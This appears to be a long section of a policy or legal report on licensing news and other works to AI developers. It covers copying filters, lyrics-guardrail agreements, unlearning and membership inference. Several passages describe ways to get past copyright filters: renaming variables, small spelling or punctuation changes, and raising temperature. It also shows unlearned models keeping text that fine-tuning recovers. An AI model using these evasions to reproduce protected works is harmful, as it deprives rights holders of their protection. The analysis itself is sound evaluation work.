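Output filters usually look for runs of n consecutive words or characters, called n-grams, that an answer shares with a protected work. If n is five words and the sentence is "Kozsó wants to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton", the software converts the sentence to lower case, removes punctuation and stores each run of five consecutive words, five sequences in all.

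Now suppose the chatbot writes "The singer Kozsó wants to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium". The software slides the same window along the answer and finds three stored sequences in a row. It merges them into one run:

run length = n + k − 1

Here k is the number of consecutive hits, so the run is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 words. The filter acts only if the run exceeds a threshold. With a 40-word threshold, this answer would pass.

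For a large collection, the developer can save space with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To store a sequence, the software calculates several positions from it and sets the bits there to one. To check a sequence, it looks at the same positions. If any bit is still zero, the sequence is certainly not in the collection. If all are one, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those bits by chance. With m bits, N stored sequences and h positions for each, the rate of false alarms is about:

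(1 − e^(−hN/m))^h

A Bloom filter with ten bits and seven positions per sequence gives a false alarm on roughly 0.8 percent of unprotected sequences. That rate is tolerable because a 41-word run is flagged only after 37 hits in a row. A bigger drawback for licensing is that the filter does not record where a sequence came from, so the developer needs a second, fuller index to cite the source or apply the right licence.

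Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter for an 800-gigabyte training collection. Storing every ten-token sequence took 40.5 gigabytes. They reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by dropping sequences that seldom recur, since models mostly memorise repeated text. A news publisher should not accept a filter without those rarer sequences in a retrieval product, because retrieval can give the model an article even if it appeared only once.

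Chatbots usually show words as the model produces them, so a filter that waits for the finished answer acts after the user has read the copied passage. The developer can instead hold back about as many words as the threshold allows, which causes a short delay.

### Blocking, rewriting or citing

When a copied run is too long, the system can block the answer, shorten it, rewrite it, or show it with a citation. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested BloomScrub, which uses rewriting. It searches the answer for copied runs using 25-character windows. If the longest run reaches the threshold, BloomScrub has a second model reword the copied parts and then checks again. After a set number of failed attempts, it can refuse to answer. The researchers gave a model the first 200 tokens of news articles and compared its output with the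 real continuations. They also tested how well each version answered factual questions.

| Safeguard | Longest overlap with the article | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 47.9% |
| System prompt | 542 characters | 44.2% |
| Blocking copied sequences as the model writes | 73 characters | 45.0% |
| Finding copied runs and rewriting them | 54 characters | 47.8% |

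The second row gives licensors reason to doubt a developer's proposal to prevent copying by instructing the model not to copy. Rewriting did best on this test, and it suits a licence that allows summaries. But the guarantee covers only exact runs of text from works in the filter. A reworded article that keeps the original's order, structure and emphasis could pass the filter and still follow the author's expression too closely.

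For a licence that allows display, citing is often the better response, since the publisher wants the link and the user gets the quotation.

### Thresholds in real products

The table draws on three companies' public documentation of their filters. GitHub's covers Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* describes the replies that Gemini sends to other software. Microsoft's covers a filter that it sells separately and that developers can attach to any model.

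| Filter | Compares the output with | Published threshold | On a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | All public repositories on GitHub | About 150 characters, including surrounding code | Discards the suggestion, or shows it with its source and licence |
| Gemini recitation check | Not published | Not published | Stops the answer with the reason "RECITATION" |
| Microsoft, text | Lyrics, news, recipes and selected web content | 200 characters of news; 11 words of lyrics | Flags the text, and the customer decides |
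| Microsoft, code | GitHub code up to 6 April 2023 | Not published | Flags the code, and the customer decides |

Two hundred characters is about 34 English words, close to the 40-word limit suggested earlier for news. Microsoft's coverage is patchier than its categories imply, since "selected web content" means only webmd.com. But the news category covers text "substantially similar" to an article as well as exact copies. It also treats links to unauthorised full-text copies as harmful, which would help with the aggregator problem.

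GitHub offered only a blocking option in June 2022. By November it had conceded in *Preview* (2022) that blocking did not suit every use, and it later added citation. Matches typically occur in fewer than one in a hundred suggestions. The filter is still optional, and some Copilot products do not support blocking, so a licence that relies on a filter like this should require the developer to keep it on. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months. This hardly matters for old code, but a newspaper's story is worth most on its first day, when such an index would not yet include it.

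Developers' complaints about the Gemini check show how a filter can block too much. In *finishReason*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, Daniel described a legal assistant that summarises contracts and court reports uploaded by its users. Gemini kept cutting the answers off, in one case after 347 tokens because the text might resemble "existing copyrighted works". Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, hit the same check while translating pages from their own website, and a reply on the forum said there was no way to bypass it. In a third thread, *Gemeni 2.5 models*, a developer complained that the check made it very hard to get answers grounded in search results.

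These are individual complaints, and Google doesn't appear to publish an error rate, but they point to a problem for licensees. A filter that doesn't take LC-1 into account may block the 40 words that Like Company agreed to. The fix is to look up the licence once the filter has identified the source. Google's citation format already has fields for the source's address, its licence and the position of the quoted text.

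Google's *Troubleshooting guide* advises developers whose requests trigger the check to make their prompts as distinctive as possible and to raise the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. This is sensible for someone summarising their own lease, but it could also turn an exact copy into a slightly altered one that an exact-match filter would miss.

### Close copies and unlisted works

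A filter that blocks only exact runs misses near-copies, as does a word limit that counts only exact runs. Ippolito and colleagues found that models produced such near-copies without being asked to. When the filter ruled out the next word of a memorised passage, the model would misspell something, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then continue with the original.

Researchers tested the 2022 version of Copilot with the filter that blocks matches to public code turned on. Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake when the prompt started with the original code. When the prompt used French variable names instead, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names, and the filter found no match. GitHub has since changed the product, but its documentation still describes a comparison over about 150 characters, so the filter may still miss some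 copies with renamed variables.

Cleaning the text before comparing it would close part of this gap. For one passage about Christopher Robin, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that a model had practically no chance of producing the exact text but a 64 percent chance of producing it with at most two token changes. The difference was due to hyphens. Software that ignores hyphens, punctuation, capitals and spacing would treat the two versions as the same. It could also allow a few changed words, as the test clause in the previous section does.

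Paraphrase is much harder to filter. Software can compare the meaning of two texts, but two newspapers' reports of the same announcement will also be close in meaning, and so will any accurate summary. Blocking text because its meaning is similar would in effect give a publisher control over facts.

A filter with a low threshold for exact word matches can block legitimate text, such as the long name of an institution or law. It can also block a quotation from a minister's speech that appears in a licensed article but that anyone is free to repeat. The developer can exempt quotations and public-domain texts, but someone has to mark them. For most licences it seems better to set the threshold near the agreed excerpt length and treat shorter overlaps as normal writing.

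A blocklist protects only the works in its index. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) tested a blocklist of word sequences on works it covered. Near-verbatim copying by a model that had memorised those works fell from 41.9 percent of the text to 2.0 percent, and the blocklist did not fire on any of 850 ordinary prompts. This is a good result for everyday use, but it is less reassuring for a critic who asks for a quotation, since ordinary prompts rarely call for one.

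Some methods offer a guarantee that needs no list. The developer keeps a "safe" model that has never trained on the protected works, and limits how far the product's answers may depart from what the safe model would write. The limit is a number, K, called a budget. If the safe model would write a given passage with probability p, the passage's surprisal is:

S = −ln p

Vijayavallabh proved that the budget K guarantees nothing about a passage when K is at least S. For passages of 50 tokens, the median S was about 160. At its developers' recommended setting, one published method allows a budget of 600 over a 200-token answer, so its certificate excluded nothing. A licensor offered "certified" protection should therefore ask what S is for its own texts.

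Vijayavallabh's alternative is to draw several answers from the safe model and show the best one. With n draws, the chance of showing any given passage is at most n times p, where p is the chance that the safe model writes it in one draw. This holds however long the answer is, because the system can show only what the safe model wrote. The weakness is the safe model, since the largest one that passed vetting had seven billion parameters, which puts it far below the models people now use as chatbots.

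### The lyrics agreement in Concord v. Anthropic

The best public example of a negotiated filter duty comes from a lawsuit that Concord, Universal and other music publishers brought against Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics. The publishers identified 500 songs and asked for an injunction that would mainly require Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and bar it from training future models on unauthorised copies of lyrics. The parties settled the request about safeguards, and Judge Eumi Lee signed the agreement on 2 January 2025.

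The *Stipulation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its safeguards ("Guardrails") in current products and apply consistent ones to the input and output of new models. Anthropic may change the safeguards if this does not "materially diminish the efficacy" of them. While the case lasts, the publishers may write to Anthropic whenever they think lyrics are getting through. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate. Anthropic must then explain in detail how and when it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can still ask the court for a quick decision, and the court can enforce the agreement.

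Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic had mostly agreed to do what it was already doing, and that the complaint procedure was the significant change. That seems right, and the procedure is worth copying because a written refusal gives the publishers something definite to take to a judge.

The duty to maintain the safeguards is harder to enforce. The agreement doesn't describe how they work, set a word limit, or record how well they performed at the start. If Anthropic changed its filter and the publishers objected, the parties would first have to argue about what the old filter caught. The agreement doesn't define "expeditiously" as a number of days, and the complaint procedure ends with the case.

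Tech Policy Press discussed the view that Anthropic gained by moving attention from training to output. The agreement leaves the training question open, and the publishers said in it that they still disputed the point. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on their lyrics while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that she also dismissed three of their claims, with permission to amend them, partly because they had not shown that Anthropic knew of infringement by its users. In October 2025 she let amended versions of the claims go ahead. A complaint procedure could help to show such knowledge, which neither side may have intended, since a developer that has received a written notice about a song will struggle to say that it didn't know.

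A licence can borrow the procedure and fill in the missing numbers. With illustrative figures, the clause for Like Company might read:

> Licensee shall compare every answer in Product Y with an index of the Articles, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing, and shall add each Article to that index before making it available for retrieval. If an answer contains more than 40 consecutive words of an Article, Licensee shall shorten the passage and link to the Article. A passage counts as consecutive if no more than one word in ten differs. Before changing the filter, Licensee shall run the 1,000 test questions in Schedule B, and shall not make a change that lets more answers exceed the limit. Licensee shall reply to a complaint within five working days, stating what it will do and when, or why it will do nothing.

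Some of the 1,000 questions should call for a short, permitted quotation. Otherwise the developer could pass the test by blocking every answer that draws on the publisher's work.

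## Deletion, unlearning and model retirement when a licence ends

When Like Company's licence ends, the developer can take the dolphin article out of new answers with one change to the licence register, and can empty the index within a day. The same deletion should cover cached answers and chat logs. Some databases only hide a deleted entry until their next clean-up, and backups may hold the old index for weeks, so the contract should set a later deletion deadline for those copies.

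Training on licensed articles still affects a model after the licence ends. If Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI lapses in December 2026, OpenAI can stop showing the articles in ChatGPT within days, but the models it trained on them will still exist.

### What a contract can require

| Term | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models survive | Nothing | The licensor has in effect sold a permanent right |
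| No new training | Keep the articles out of later training runs | Existing models stay in service and can help to train new ones |
| Certified deletion | Delete the source files and sign a statement | The weights do not change |
| Unlearning | Alter the model so that it behaves as if it had not seen the articles | No agreed test of success |
| Retraining | Train a replacement without the articles | Cost |
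| Retirement | Stop offering the model | The developer may keep the weights and use them internally |

Developers will usually ask for the right to keep using their trained models after the licence ends, and a licensor can reasonably sell that right if the price reflects it. The end date then limits only the supply of new articles. The clause should expressly allow the developer to keep and run the weights, because under the Munich court's reasoning a model that can reproduce the text would otherwise become an unlicensed copy.

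A ban on new training needs a definition of "new". A developer that fine-tunes the old model on unrelated data after expiry doesn't use the articles again, but it does carry the old weights into a new version. Distillation leaves a bigger gap, because the earlier definition of Derived Material does not cover text written by a model that was merely trained on an Article. The developer could therefore train a successor on the old model's answers without breaching the clause. A complete ban on this would be hard on developers, who routinely use older models to prepare training data, but it makes sense once the old model is due for retirement.

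Deleting source files too early can hurt the licensor. Most unlearning methods need the text the model is meant to forget, and an output filter needs an index of the text it blocks. If the developer keeps the model but deletes everything else, nothing prevents the model from reproducing an article. The developer should finish any unlearning before deleting the files and should keep the filter's index, preferably in a form that doesn't store readable text, such as a Bloom filter.

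Retirement costs less if the contract allows for the speed at which developers replace their models. Anthropic removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application about nine months after releasing it. A developer that has 18 months to withdraw a model may well have stopped promoting it by then, although business customers who built software around it will complain. For a training licence, the terms might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

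> When this licence ends, Licensee shall not start any training run that uses the Articles or Derived Material. It shall delete every copy of both within 30 days and every backup within 90 days, except the index used to filter answers. Within 18 months it shall stop offering any model trained on the Articles, and after that date it shall not use such a model for any purpose, including to produce training data. Licensee may keep weights that a court or statute requires it to preserve, and shall tell Licensor that it has done so. An officer of Licensee shall certify each step in writing.

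### Deletion terms at Reddit, Anthropic and Suno

Reddit requires deletion while a licence is still running. Its public rules require developers to delete stored posts and comments that users have removed from the site, even if the developer has stripped out the user's name. Its contracts with Google and OpenAI are private, but in its June 2025 complaint against Anthropic, Reddit described a compliance feed that notifies its licensees when a user deletes something.

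A feed like this suits a retrieval index well, because software can match each notice to an entry and delete it. It affects trained models more slowly, because if a user deletes a post the day after a training run ends, the notice can only keep the post out of the next run. The post would disappear from the products on sale over a few years, provided the developer applies the deletions to its stored dataset before every run and retires its older models. There is no indication in the public material that Reddit's licensees must retrain or withdraw a model early.

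The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the books it downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. It doesn't require Anthropic to destroy or retrain a model, and it doesn't cover the books Anthropic bought and scanned. These limits match the judge's ruling. A publisher whose licence has expired can cite the settlement as an example of a duty to delete files, but it doesn't support a claim on the model's weights.

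Warner Music obtained more from Suno, the music generator it had sued. When the two companies settled in November 2025, they promised in a press release that new licensed models would arrive in 2026 and that the current ones would then "be deprecated" (Music Business Worldwide, *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*). Suno launched the new generation, v6, on 9 September 2026, and its *Introducing v6* confirmed that it would retire its previous models. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that Suno would retire them the same day and that it had trained v6 from scratch on different data (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, 2026).

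Suno retired its disputed models and trained replacements, which is the strongest public example of a developer doing so under an agreement. The older models stayed in service for more than nine months after the settlement, so Warner in effect accepted a long notice period.

"Deprecated" is a weak word for a contract, though, because software companies use it for a version they discourage people from using and plan to withdraw. None of the public statements mentions deleting the old weights. Suno may not be free to delete them yet, because Universal and Sony are still suing over the training of its past models and a company in litigation generally has to preserve relevant evidence.

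It is also hard to know what went into v6. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Brody described the training data as licensed Warner music combined with data from Suno's users. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, points out that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much of them. The user data consists of preferences, which Suno collects by generating two versions of each song and recording which one the user liked. Many of those preferences presumably concern songs made by the retired models. A choice between two songs carries far less information than a recording, but a clause that bans any use of the old models' output would have to specify whether the ban covers these preferences.

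### How approximate unlearning works

Training a new model without the licensed text is exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model to get a similar result for much less money, usually in these steps:

1. The developer collects a forget set, meaning the articles to remove, and a retain set of other text that the model should still handle well.
2. It measures the model's loss on each set. A low loss on the forget set means that the model still predicts those articles easily.
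3. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, which is ordinary training in reverse. At the same time it trains normally on the retain set to limit the damage.
4. It repeats step 3 until the model predicts the forgotten articles badly enough, and then tests what is left.

The loss in step 3 can rise almost without limit, and a developer that keeps pushing it up will also damage the model's knowledge of similar subjects. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, published in August, set a stopping point. Their method looks for the weights w that give the lowest loss on the retain set, L_r, as long as the loss on the forget set, L_f, is at least a chosen threshold α:

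minimise L_r(w) subject to L_f(w) ≥ α

A multiplier, λ, controls how hard the software pushes on the forget set. After each step the software updates it, with μ as a fixed rate:

λ_new = max(0, λ + μ(α − L_f))

Suppose α is 4, which means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 2 percent, and μ is 0.1. While L_f is 1, λ grows by 0.3 at each step and the push gets stronger. Once L_f reaches 5, λ shrinks by 0.1 at each step. When λ reaches zero, the software trains only on the retain set.

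The method also checks the threshold at the nearby setting of the weights where the forgotten text would be easiest to recover, so that a tiny change to the model doesn't bring the text back. Choi and colleagues say that this protects only against small changes in the weights, and that it doesn't by itself make the model resistant to adversarial prompts or attempts to recover the text.

A threshold of this kind may be hard to write into a contract because Choi and colleagues found no universal value for α. The best choice may depend on the data, the size of the model and the test. A loss of 4 on the forget set also shows only that the model predicts the articles badly when given them in their original form.

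### Scores below the retrained model

MUSE, a benchmark from 2024, evaluates unlearning in six ways. The first four are verbatim memorisation, knowledge of the forgotten text, privacy leakage and retained knowledge. The other two, scalability and sustainability, concern what happens when the amount of text to be removed grows and when removal requests arrive one after another. They matter to a developer with dozens of licences that end on different dates, because a method that works for one removal may badly damage the model after ten.

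The Books part of the benchmark uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set. The researchers can afford to train a comparison model without the books, which a commercial developer generally can't. Choi and colleagues report these results for the first four measures on a model with seven billion parameters:

| Measure | How the test works | Before unlearning | Retrained without the books | After SAUL |
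|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | The model continues a passage, and software compares the result with the book | 99.8 | 14.3 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge of the books | The model answers questions about them | 59.4 | 28.9 | 0.77 |
| Privacy leakage | A membership inference test, scaled so that the retrained model scores 0 | −57.5 | 0.0 | −16.7 |
| Retained knowledge | The model answers questions about material it should still know | 66.9 | 74.5 | 48.3 |

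Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the books, and the retrained model shows how such a model behaves. It scores 14.3 on the verbatim test because any two passages of English share some words in the same order. SAUL's lower score of 0.00 means that the unlearned model's continuations had practically no words in common with the real ones, not even "the" or "and" in a matching position. A model that had never read Harry Potter would not write like that, so the unlearned model has probably learned to produce nothing, or gibberish, when a prompt resembles the books.

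The other rows fit this explanation. The retrained model could answer some questions about the books from related material, while the unlearned model could answer almost none. The unlearned model's privacy leakage score is on the same side of zero as the original model's, so the membership test still finds traces of the books. It also scored about a third lower than the retrained model on retained knowledge. One competing method had a leakage score much closer to zero, at −2.1, but its retained knowledge score fell to 39.0.

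Whether a method passes can also depend on the test. On TOFU, a benchmark built from invented authors, Choi and colleagues reproduced the published forgetting score of a rival method called BLUR. But when a GPT model judged the actual answers, the model treated with BLUR still revealed 36 percent of what it was supposed to have forgotten. A contract that promises unlearning should therefore name the tests and set lower and upper limits for each score. Without a retrained model, the parties can only estimate those limits, for example from the model's scores on comparable articles published after its training.

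### Text that comes back

If unlearning only stops the model from expressing the text, the information should still be somewhere inside it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next while it processes a prompt. They trained a small decoder, or probe, to turn the hidden states at each layer back into text, using 80 percent of the forgotten questions and answers for training and the rest for testing.

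One question in the news part of the MUSE benchmark asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a widely used method, the model answered 2004 instead of the correct 2005, but a probe could still read 2005 from the layer three before the last. The same pattern held for most of the methods tested, on three benchmarks.

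A mathematical argument in the same paper explains how this can happen. The last layer of a model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the hidden state varies along some direction according to whether the answer is 2004 or 2005, and unlearning adjusts the last layer so that movement in this direction adds an equal amount to every score. The output then contains no information about the year, but the hidden state contains as much as before.

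Reisizadeh and colleagues produced more practical evidence for a licensor by fine-tuning the unlearned models on a small part of the news articles targeted for unlearning, then repeating the verbatim test.

| Method | Verbatim score after unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO, a simplified version | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SAM, designed to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
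| PARS, which trains against the probes | 0.9 | 26.8 |

The original model scored 56.3, so NPO looked almost perfect at first, but after further training the score returned to nearly three quarters of the original. NPO also did badly without further training when the researchers drew 64 answers to each prompt instead of one, with a leakage score of 90.9 against 96.4 for the original model.

The relearning figures probably overstate how much text had survived. After relearning, SimNPO scored higher than the original model, so the extra training must have taught it some of the text again. The comparison doesn't include a model retrained without the articles, which would show how much a model could learn from the same fine-tuning alone. PARS, the researchers' own method, held up best. They describe its verbatim score after relearning as 61 percent lower than SAM's, but 26.8 is only about 35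 percent lower than 41.3.

How much this residue matters to a publisher depends on who can train the model. If the developer keeps the weights secret and sells no fine-tuning, users may never find the residue. If customers can fine-tune the model, or anyone can download it, someone might recover part of an archive by training the model on a few old articles. The developer could also do this accidentally by training the model on a web crawl that contains copies of the articles.

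*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tries to measure the residue directly. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states could still tell whether a passage belonged to the forget set after all the main unlearning methods. The paper also compares the model before and after unlearning. Suppose the original hidden states carried 0.8 bits of information about whether a passage was in the set, and 0.5 of those bits also appear in the unlearned model. Then 0.3 bits have gone and 0.5 are "residual knowledge", which the paper reports is associated with vulnerability to reconstruction attacks.

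The estimate is a lower bound on the true amount, so a high score is good evidence that unlearning failed. A low score is much weaker evidence that it worked, since a better classifier might find more. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run the test.

### Evidence that the developer computes

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, proposed in November that a developer should be able to show the owner of deleted data some evidence of the deletion. Their statistic compares the model before and after unlearning. For each token of a passage, it takes the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the correct token, and then averages these differences:

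G = average of (ln p_original − ln p_unlearned)

If the original model gave the correct token a probability of 80 percent and the unlearned model gives it 0.2 percent, the gap for that token is about 6. The developer shows that G is large for the articles it was asked to forget and close to zero for everything else. The researchers tested eleven unlearning methods and found that several left no clear gap, so they added a training stage that raises G to 6 on the forget set and holds it near zero on the retain set. On the news part of MUSE, their full procedure raised the average separation between the two sets from 0.85 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

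This evidence would satisfy few licensors. It shows that the developer changed the model's behaviour on the right articles, which is better than a bare promise. But the developer computes the figure itself, from two models that the licensor can't see, after training one of them to produce a good figure. A model that retains the text but suppresses it could also have a large gap.

The second stage of the method is worse for a licensor who wanted the old model withdrawn, because it keeps the model trained on the licensed articles in service permanently. A large gap can let outsiders detect which texts a model has unlearned, so the system hides the gap by having the original model draft every answer and the unlearned model check the drafts. If G is too high, the system rejects the draft and tries again with the offending words blocked. Tiwary and colleagues assume that both sets of weights remain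 secret, and warn against using the method on open-weight models.

A private individual may want the gap hidden so that nobody learns a company held their data, but a publisher that announced its licence in a press release has little reason to care. The publisher might do better to ask for the first stage alone and accept the loss of quality that unlearning causes. On MUSE's news articles, the full system reduced average performance on retained text from 0.57 to 0.38, because the articles to forget and those to keep covered similar subjects and the filter blocked correct answers. A developer that removed one newspaper and kept its rivals would face the same overlap.

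### Designs that make removal possible

A developer can avoid most of these problems if it decides before training which parts of the model each licensor's text may change.

The oldest such design, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described in 2021, divides the training data into shards. The developer trains a separate model on each shard and combines their answers, such as by a vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a checkpoint saved before training reached the document. The removal is exact because the retrained model was never trained on the document. With 20 shards, removing one document takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

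The saving disappears if a publisher's articles are spread at random. With S shards and k articles, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

Deleting 50 articles scattered over 20 shards would affect about 18 of the shards. The developer should therefore put each licensor's whole archive in one shard and train last on the text whose licence ends soonest, so that it can restart from a late checkpoint. The main drawbacks are that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data and that all 20 models must run to answer a question. These may be acceptable for a small classifier, but the method is poorly suited to a chatbot.

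*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mostly shared model with a removable module for each data owner. The process starts with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. Each owner takes a copy, freezes the public part, and trains an extra module on its own data without sharing the data. The developer then joins the modules into a single model, in which a router picks the modules that suit each token. When an owner leaves, the developer deletes its module and the matching row of the router, and no further training is needed.

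The *FlexOlmo* experiments used seven simulated closed collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. Removing the news module reduced the model's ability to write news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. In a smaller test with four sets of data, *FlexOlmo* averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data without restrictions, though that model used twice as much computing power for training. In one test, *FlexOlmo* needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model of the same family.

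Shi and colleagues say that removing a module guarantees complete removal of its data. That holds for the data the owner used in the module, but a publisher should check three other ways its articles could affect the model. The public web text may contain copies of them. An optional stage tunes the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's data, so a faint trace of the departed owner's choices could survive in the router's remaining rows. And if the developer fine-tunes the whole joined model, the owner's text can influence weights outside its module.

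While the module is in place, it may also be possible to extract some of the text it was trained on. With the mathematics module, the model reproduced 0.7 percent of the sampled documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for the public model alone. A developer could also keep a copy of the module after the licence ends. But because the module is a file, a contract can identify it and require its deletion, which is much more definite than a promise to remove an archive's influence from billions of shared weights.

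The third design separates the data during a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method designed to let a developer switch off dangerous knowledge, such as virology, for most users and leave it on for approved ones. GRAM adds a small module to the network for each restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the software always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Switching off the virology module after training gives a model that performs much like one trained without the virology papers.

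GRAM produced five versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering the data would have taken five runs. Fine-tuning also recovered much less of the removed knowledge than it did after ordinary unlearning. The result on missing labels should interest publishers most, because a developer's web crawl will contain unlabelled copies of licensed articles. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, the GRAM model did as well on the subject it was supposed to lack as an unrestricted model would have done with 60% of the training effort. The figure for data filtering was 85%, so GRAM had removed more. This is probably because a module that has specialised in a subject absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

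For a licence, however, GRAM has a serious defect in its usual settings. In the experiment with real data, the restricted text updated the shared weights half of the time, so switching off a module does not remove what the model learned from those updates. The developer could set that share to zero, but the model would then learn the licensed material somewhat less well. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to five billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and did not test the effect of later training the model to follow instructions.

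Neither modular design has been tested with nearly as many licensors as a large developer deals with. *FlexOlmo* had seven closed collections, and GRAM reached 20 categories only on simple children's stories. A developer with dozens of publishers could group the archives by the year their licences end and train one module for each year. It could then switch off the 2028 module on 31 December 2028, but a publisher that wanted to leave early would have to wait for the others or pay to have the module retrained without its archive.

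## Detecting forbidden use from outside

Suppose Like Company signs the model clause, which allows retrieval and display but forbids training, and a year later Model X's answers seem to contain too much detail from the company's stories. The company can't see the developer's records, so it can only ask the model questions and read the answers, like any other user.

Product Y retrieves articles by design, so a correct answer about Kozsó's dolphins is what the company agreed to. To find out whether Model X was trained on the articles, the company has to question it with retrieval switched off. Many developers sell programmers that kind of access, but if this one offers Model X only inside Product Y, an outsider can hardly test it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has a similar ambiguity. Its text contains a secret string, known as a canary, that a model could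 repeat only after seeing it. *AgentFairBench* treats a repeated canary as proof that the text was in either the model's training data or its prompt, but the canary does not show which.

The best evidence the company can get from outside is the bare model reproducing long passages of an article. Few models will do that for a regional news story, so the other methods rely on weaker evidence.

### Scores, comparison sets and false alarms

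Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using only queries. The simplest score is the model's loss on the item. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an item with a low loss is more likely to be one of them (*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, 2021). A popular variant called Min-K% averages only over the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, because any fluent model predicts the easy ones.

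As in the earlier extraction test, the tester needs controls, which are similar articles that the developer certainly did not use. Suppose 1,000 such articles mostly have losses between 2.5 and 3.5, and ten have losses below 2.1. If the tester flags every article with a loss below 2.1, the false positive rate is 1 percent. The tester would then flag a dolphin article with a loss of 2.0.

That single flag proves very little. If Like Company tests 1,000 articles that the developer never used, it should expect about 10 flags. If it gets 30 instead, the chance of getting that many by luck is roughly one in five million, which is strong evidence that the developer used some of the collection. But about 10 of those 30 flags are probably false alarms, and nobody can tell which ones.

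The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions that the comparison is fair and the tests are independent. If Like Company's articles are slightly easier to predict than the comparison articles, so that the true false positive rate is 3 percent, an innocent developer would be expected to produce 30 flags. The tests would not be independent if the 1,000 articles were 50 running stories with 20 near-identical updates each, and all the updates of a story got the same result. The expected number of flags would still be 10, but the chance of 30 or more would rise from one in five million to about 9 percent.

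Collection-level tests, usually called dataset inference, generally compare the average scores of two groups instead of counting flags. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tried both single-file and collection-level tests on four open models that generate sound or music. They measured the single-file tests by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random training file scores higher than a random unused one, so guessing gives 50 percent. No single-file test got above about 55 percent on three of the models, but the AUC reached about 70 percent on TANGO, which was trained on only 46,000 clips.

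The collection tests worked on all four models, at a significance level of 1 percent. They needed 20 samples for TANGO, 300 for two other models and 900 for the fourth. A record label can supply that many, though most individual artists probably can't. Unlike a label, the researchers could also draw their unused files from test sets that the models' makers had held back, so the used and unused files came from the same source. Proboszcz and colleagues ask developers to keep and disclose such sets for this reason.

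Single-file detection has not improved much since. *AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, November 2026) reported an AUC of 60 percent for a new method tested on models that answer questions about recordings. The method has the model write questions about a recording, then measures how confidently the model answers them. Older methods adapted to the same task did little better than chance.

Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text become less accurate as the amount of other training data grows. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model on 500 documents from each of several sources, mixed with other text. With 500 million tokens of other text, the best test had an AUC of 72 to 85 percent, where 50 percent is chance. With five billion, its AUC fell to between 51 and 55 percent. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens,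 so a publisher can expect very little from testing for one article that appeared once.

### The search for a fair comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a strong score isn't proof, because the test's false positive rate can't practically be measured. That rate is the chance that the test would flag the article if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the article. An outsider can't do this without knowing the rest of the training data, and even the developer would find it far too expensive.

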